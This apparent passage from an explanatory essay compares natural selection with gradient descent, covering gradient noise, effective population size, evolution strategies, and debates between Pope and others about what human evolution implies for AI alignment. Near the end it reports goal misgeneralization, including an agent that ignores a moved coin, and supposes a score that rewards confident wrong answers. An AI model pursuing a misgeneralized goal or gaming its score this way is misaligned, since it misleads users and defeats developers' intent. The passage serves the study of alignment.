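To quantify the noise, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) defined a gradient noise scale in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the individual gradients divided by the square of the true gradient. In the example above, it is 10² / 0.1², or 10,000 examples. Enlarging a batch that is well below this size makes each step substantially better, but when the batch is already well above it, the extra examples are mostly wasted. They found that the noise scale roughly predicted the largest useful batch size in tasks from image recognition to video games, and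 that it tended to rise during training.

Later researchers measured the useful batch size more directly in language models. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that the useful batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off as training proceeds. By increasing the batch size during training, they matched an earlier model's performance with 43% fewer steps. Developers can therefore adjust gradient noise during training, but nothing similar adjusted drift in our ancestors.

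### Effective size as an inverse temperature

Physics offers another way to compare drift with gradient noise. At low temperature, a physical system is usually in one of its lowest-energy states, and heating it makes higher-energy states more common. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that some models of evolution follow the same mathematics.

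*Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains the correspondence: population size acts like the inverse of temperature, and the logarithm of fitness acts like negative energy. When mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run probability of finding a population with a particular genotype is proportional to

e^(2Ne × f)

where f is the logarithm of the genotype's fitness. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives this factor of 2Ne for the Wright-Fisher model.

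With an Ne of 10,000, a genotype is about 485 million times as likely as the alternative if its fitness advantage is 0.001, but only 1.2 times as likely if its advantage is 0.00001.

Small populations may also spend most of their time with slightly imperfect genotypes, because these far outnumber the perfect ones. Suppose one genotype is perfect and 1,000 others each have a fitness 0.0001 lower. With an Ne of 10,000, the population is about seven times as likely to have the perfect genotype as any particular imperfect one, but it has one of the imperfect ones more than 99% of the time. With an Ne of 100,000, it almost always has the perfect one. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* describes the same trade-off between the fitness of genotypes and their number in the evolution of proteins that bind to DNA.

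Sella and Hirsh also found that beneficial and harmful changes are equally frequent once such a system reaches a steady state. Otherwise, fitness would keep rising or falling. Selection still acts, but it no longer produces a net improvement.

Smith and Le (2018), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, developed a similar idea for neural networks. They estimated the strength of the random fluctuations as approximately

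g ≈ learning rate × number of training examples / batch size

A larger batch therefore acts somewhat like a larger effective population, and both act somewhat like a lower temperature. Doubling the learning rate has about the same effect on the noise as halving the batch size.

The resemblance is limited, however. In *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) point out that the link between population size and temperature comes from a model with rare, independent mutations and a constant environment. They propose a broader theory that matches quantities in physics, evolution and machine learning. In it, effective population size corresponds to the number of neurons in a network, and temperature is a separate quantity. So there is no agreed way to translate Ne into a property of AI training.

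Gradient noise also differs between parameters, because the gradient varies more across training examples for some parameters than for others, so a single temperature cannot fully describe it. Sella and Hirsh's formula applies to a steady state, and developers often stop training large models before they reach one.

### Does natural selection have the same noise as gradient descent?

Writers on an AI forum disagreed about how closely natural selection resembles AI training. One modelled a parent that leaves an exact copy and a slightly mutated one, with selection more likely to keep the fitter copy. If mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction, the successful ones point, on average, in the direction that increases fitness fastest. The writer concluded that natural selection is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent under these assumptions.

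A critic replied that the noise in gradient descent differs from the noise in the model of natural selection. If two parameters do not affect the average loss, but each training example pushes either both up or both down, random fluctuations in gradient descent always move the two together. In that model of selection, a mutation that raises one and lowers the other is as likely as one that raises both. The critic also objected that step size depends on the slope differently in the two processes.

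The writer conceded that the proof did not show that the noise was equivalent, but considered this minor. Real organisms face varied environments, which could also produce correlated genetic changes. A second version of the model included larger populations and recombination, but the critic found its presentation too informal to trust.

The writer's proof shows that evolution and AI training both tend to make local improvements. The critic's objection matters more when several solutions have the same score, because noise can then influence which one the process reaches. Those solutions may behave very differently in new conditions, so the proof gives little reason to expect evolution and AI training to generalise in the same way.

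### AI training with a population

Some AI training does use a population. In a method called evolution strategies, a computer makes many slightly altered versions of a model, scores each one, and combines the alterations into a single new model, giving more weight to those that scored well:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × random alteration)

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method with a population of only 30 to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion parameters. On a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods for every model they tested. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, developed a faster version that can use populations of hundreds of thousands, and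 found it competitive with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

In a natural population with an effective size of 30, selection would have little effect on advantages much below 1/60, or 1.7%. Evolution strategies avoid this limit because all 30 versions of the model contribute to one successor and the computer makes new random changes at every step. Errors can therefore average out over time, as in gradient descent. The number of models is not an effective population size in Wright's sense.

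Two methods with similar scores can also have different side effects. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that evolution strategies came close to a reinforcement learning method on mathematics and reasoning, but caused models to lose more of their earlier abilities.

### Pope's objection: evolution shaped how people learn

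Pope also thinks AI training is better compared to learning within one person's lifetime than to evolution. Natural selection changes genes, which influence how a person learns and what they find rewarding, and the person's values then develop through experience. Gradient descent instead changes the parameters that directly determine how an AI system behaves.

Learning in the brain is also much faster than natural selection. Pope calculates that if a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection changes the genes only once in that time and does not stop a person who starts to learn something that lowers fitness.

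This affects how we should interpret modern behaviour. Pope argues that people today are the result of a new training run. Someone who grows up with contraception and supermarkets learns different things from someone who grew up as a forager, even if their genes are similar. The usual view is that evolution trained humans in one environment and the same trained system now behaves differently in another.

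If he is right, effective population size limits how precisely selection could shape the learning process, but not how precisely a person learns. It would then be even weaker evidence about whether AI training will produce the intended goals.

Researchers disagree about how much of human behaviour comes from learning. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. But he noted that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to their view. The more our genes specify particular drives, the stronger the comparison between evolution and AI training becomes.

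AI training can also have more than one level. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. The reward model's role is somewhat like that of the brain's reward system. Unlike evolution, developers can examine the results and change the process before training ends.

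Pope also argues that human learning provides much more evidence than human evolution, because evolution produced our species only once while billions of people have each learned their own values. This argument is reasonable for questions about how different experiences affect values, but not for questions about the reward system that nearly all people share.

In the comments on Pope's essay, Nora Belrose suggested that human drives were easy to instil because food, sex and love give frequent feedback within a lifetime. Genetic fitness gives much less feedback, and most of it comes too late. Wei Dai was less optimistic, arguing that if evolution had to settle for easier targets, AI developers may also find the goals they really want too difficult to instil. He noted that some people care about abstract aims whose results lie far in the future, and that immediate rewards do not easily explain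 this. Belrose replied that such aims emerged over thousands of years of cultural development, whereas developers could train AI systems to imitate the human reasoning behind them.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that Pope argues that human evolution supports nobody's forecast about AI, including his own side's. By that standard, Cannell's optimistic reading of human population growth would also be much weaker.

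### Does greater precision make the result safer?

Optimists can argue that a more precise process should produce systems that fit their training objective better. If natural selection left flaws in human drives because it could not correct small errors, gradient descent may be able to correct similar errors in AI. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, makes the related point that developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them.

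Two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. If developers reward a system for pressing a green button that is always on the left, a system whose goal is to press green buttons will get the same score as one whose goal is to press left buttons. Eliminating gradient noise would not help, because the score favours neither goal. To separate the two goals, the developers would have to include cases where the green button is on the right.

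Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played competently but often ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned the wrong goal.

If our ancestors' effective population size had been a hundred times larger, selection could have shaped their drives in response to much smaller differences in fitness. But without reliable contraception, selection still could not have favoured people who would have used it less. A larger effective size also wouldn't necessarily have led them to understand genetic fitness, since fruit flies can have far larger effective sizes than humans and don't understand it.

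More precise optimisation can make a badly chosen objective more dangerous. If a score rewards confident answers slightly more than correct ones, a noisy process might not respond to the difference, while a precise one could produce a system that gives wrong answers confidently. Whether greater precision helps therefore depends on how well the score represents what the developers want.

It is also unclear whether noise itself improves behaviour on new data. Smith and Le found that an intermediate batch size gave the best accuracy on images outside the training set, which suggests some noise can help. But in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues matched the usual performance on an image task without minibatch noise by adding other constraints to training. Both studies tested new images of a familiar kind. Predicting how a system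 will act when it gains new abilities or options is much harder.

Experiments on language models can distinguish between two possible explanations for a failure. If more data or less noise fixes the problem, imprecise training was probably the cause. If the system fails only when two goals that always matched in training no longer match, developers need different training examples or a better objective.
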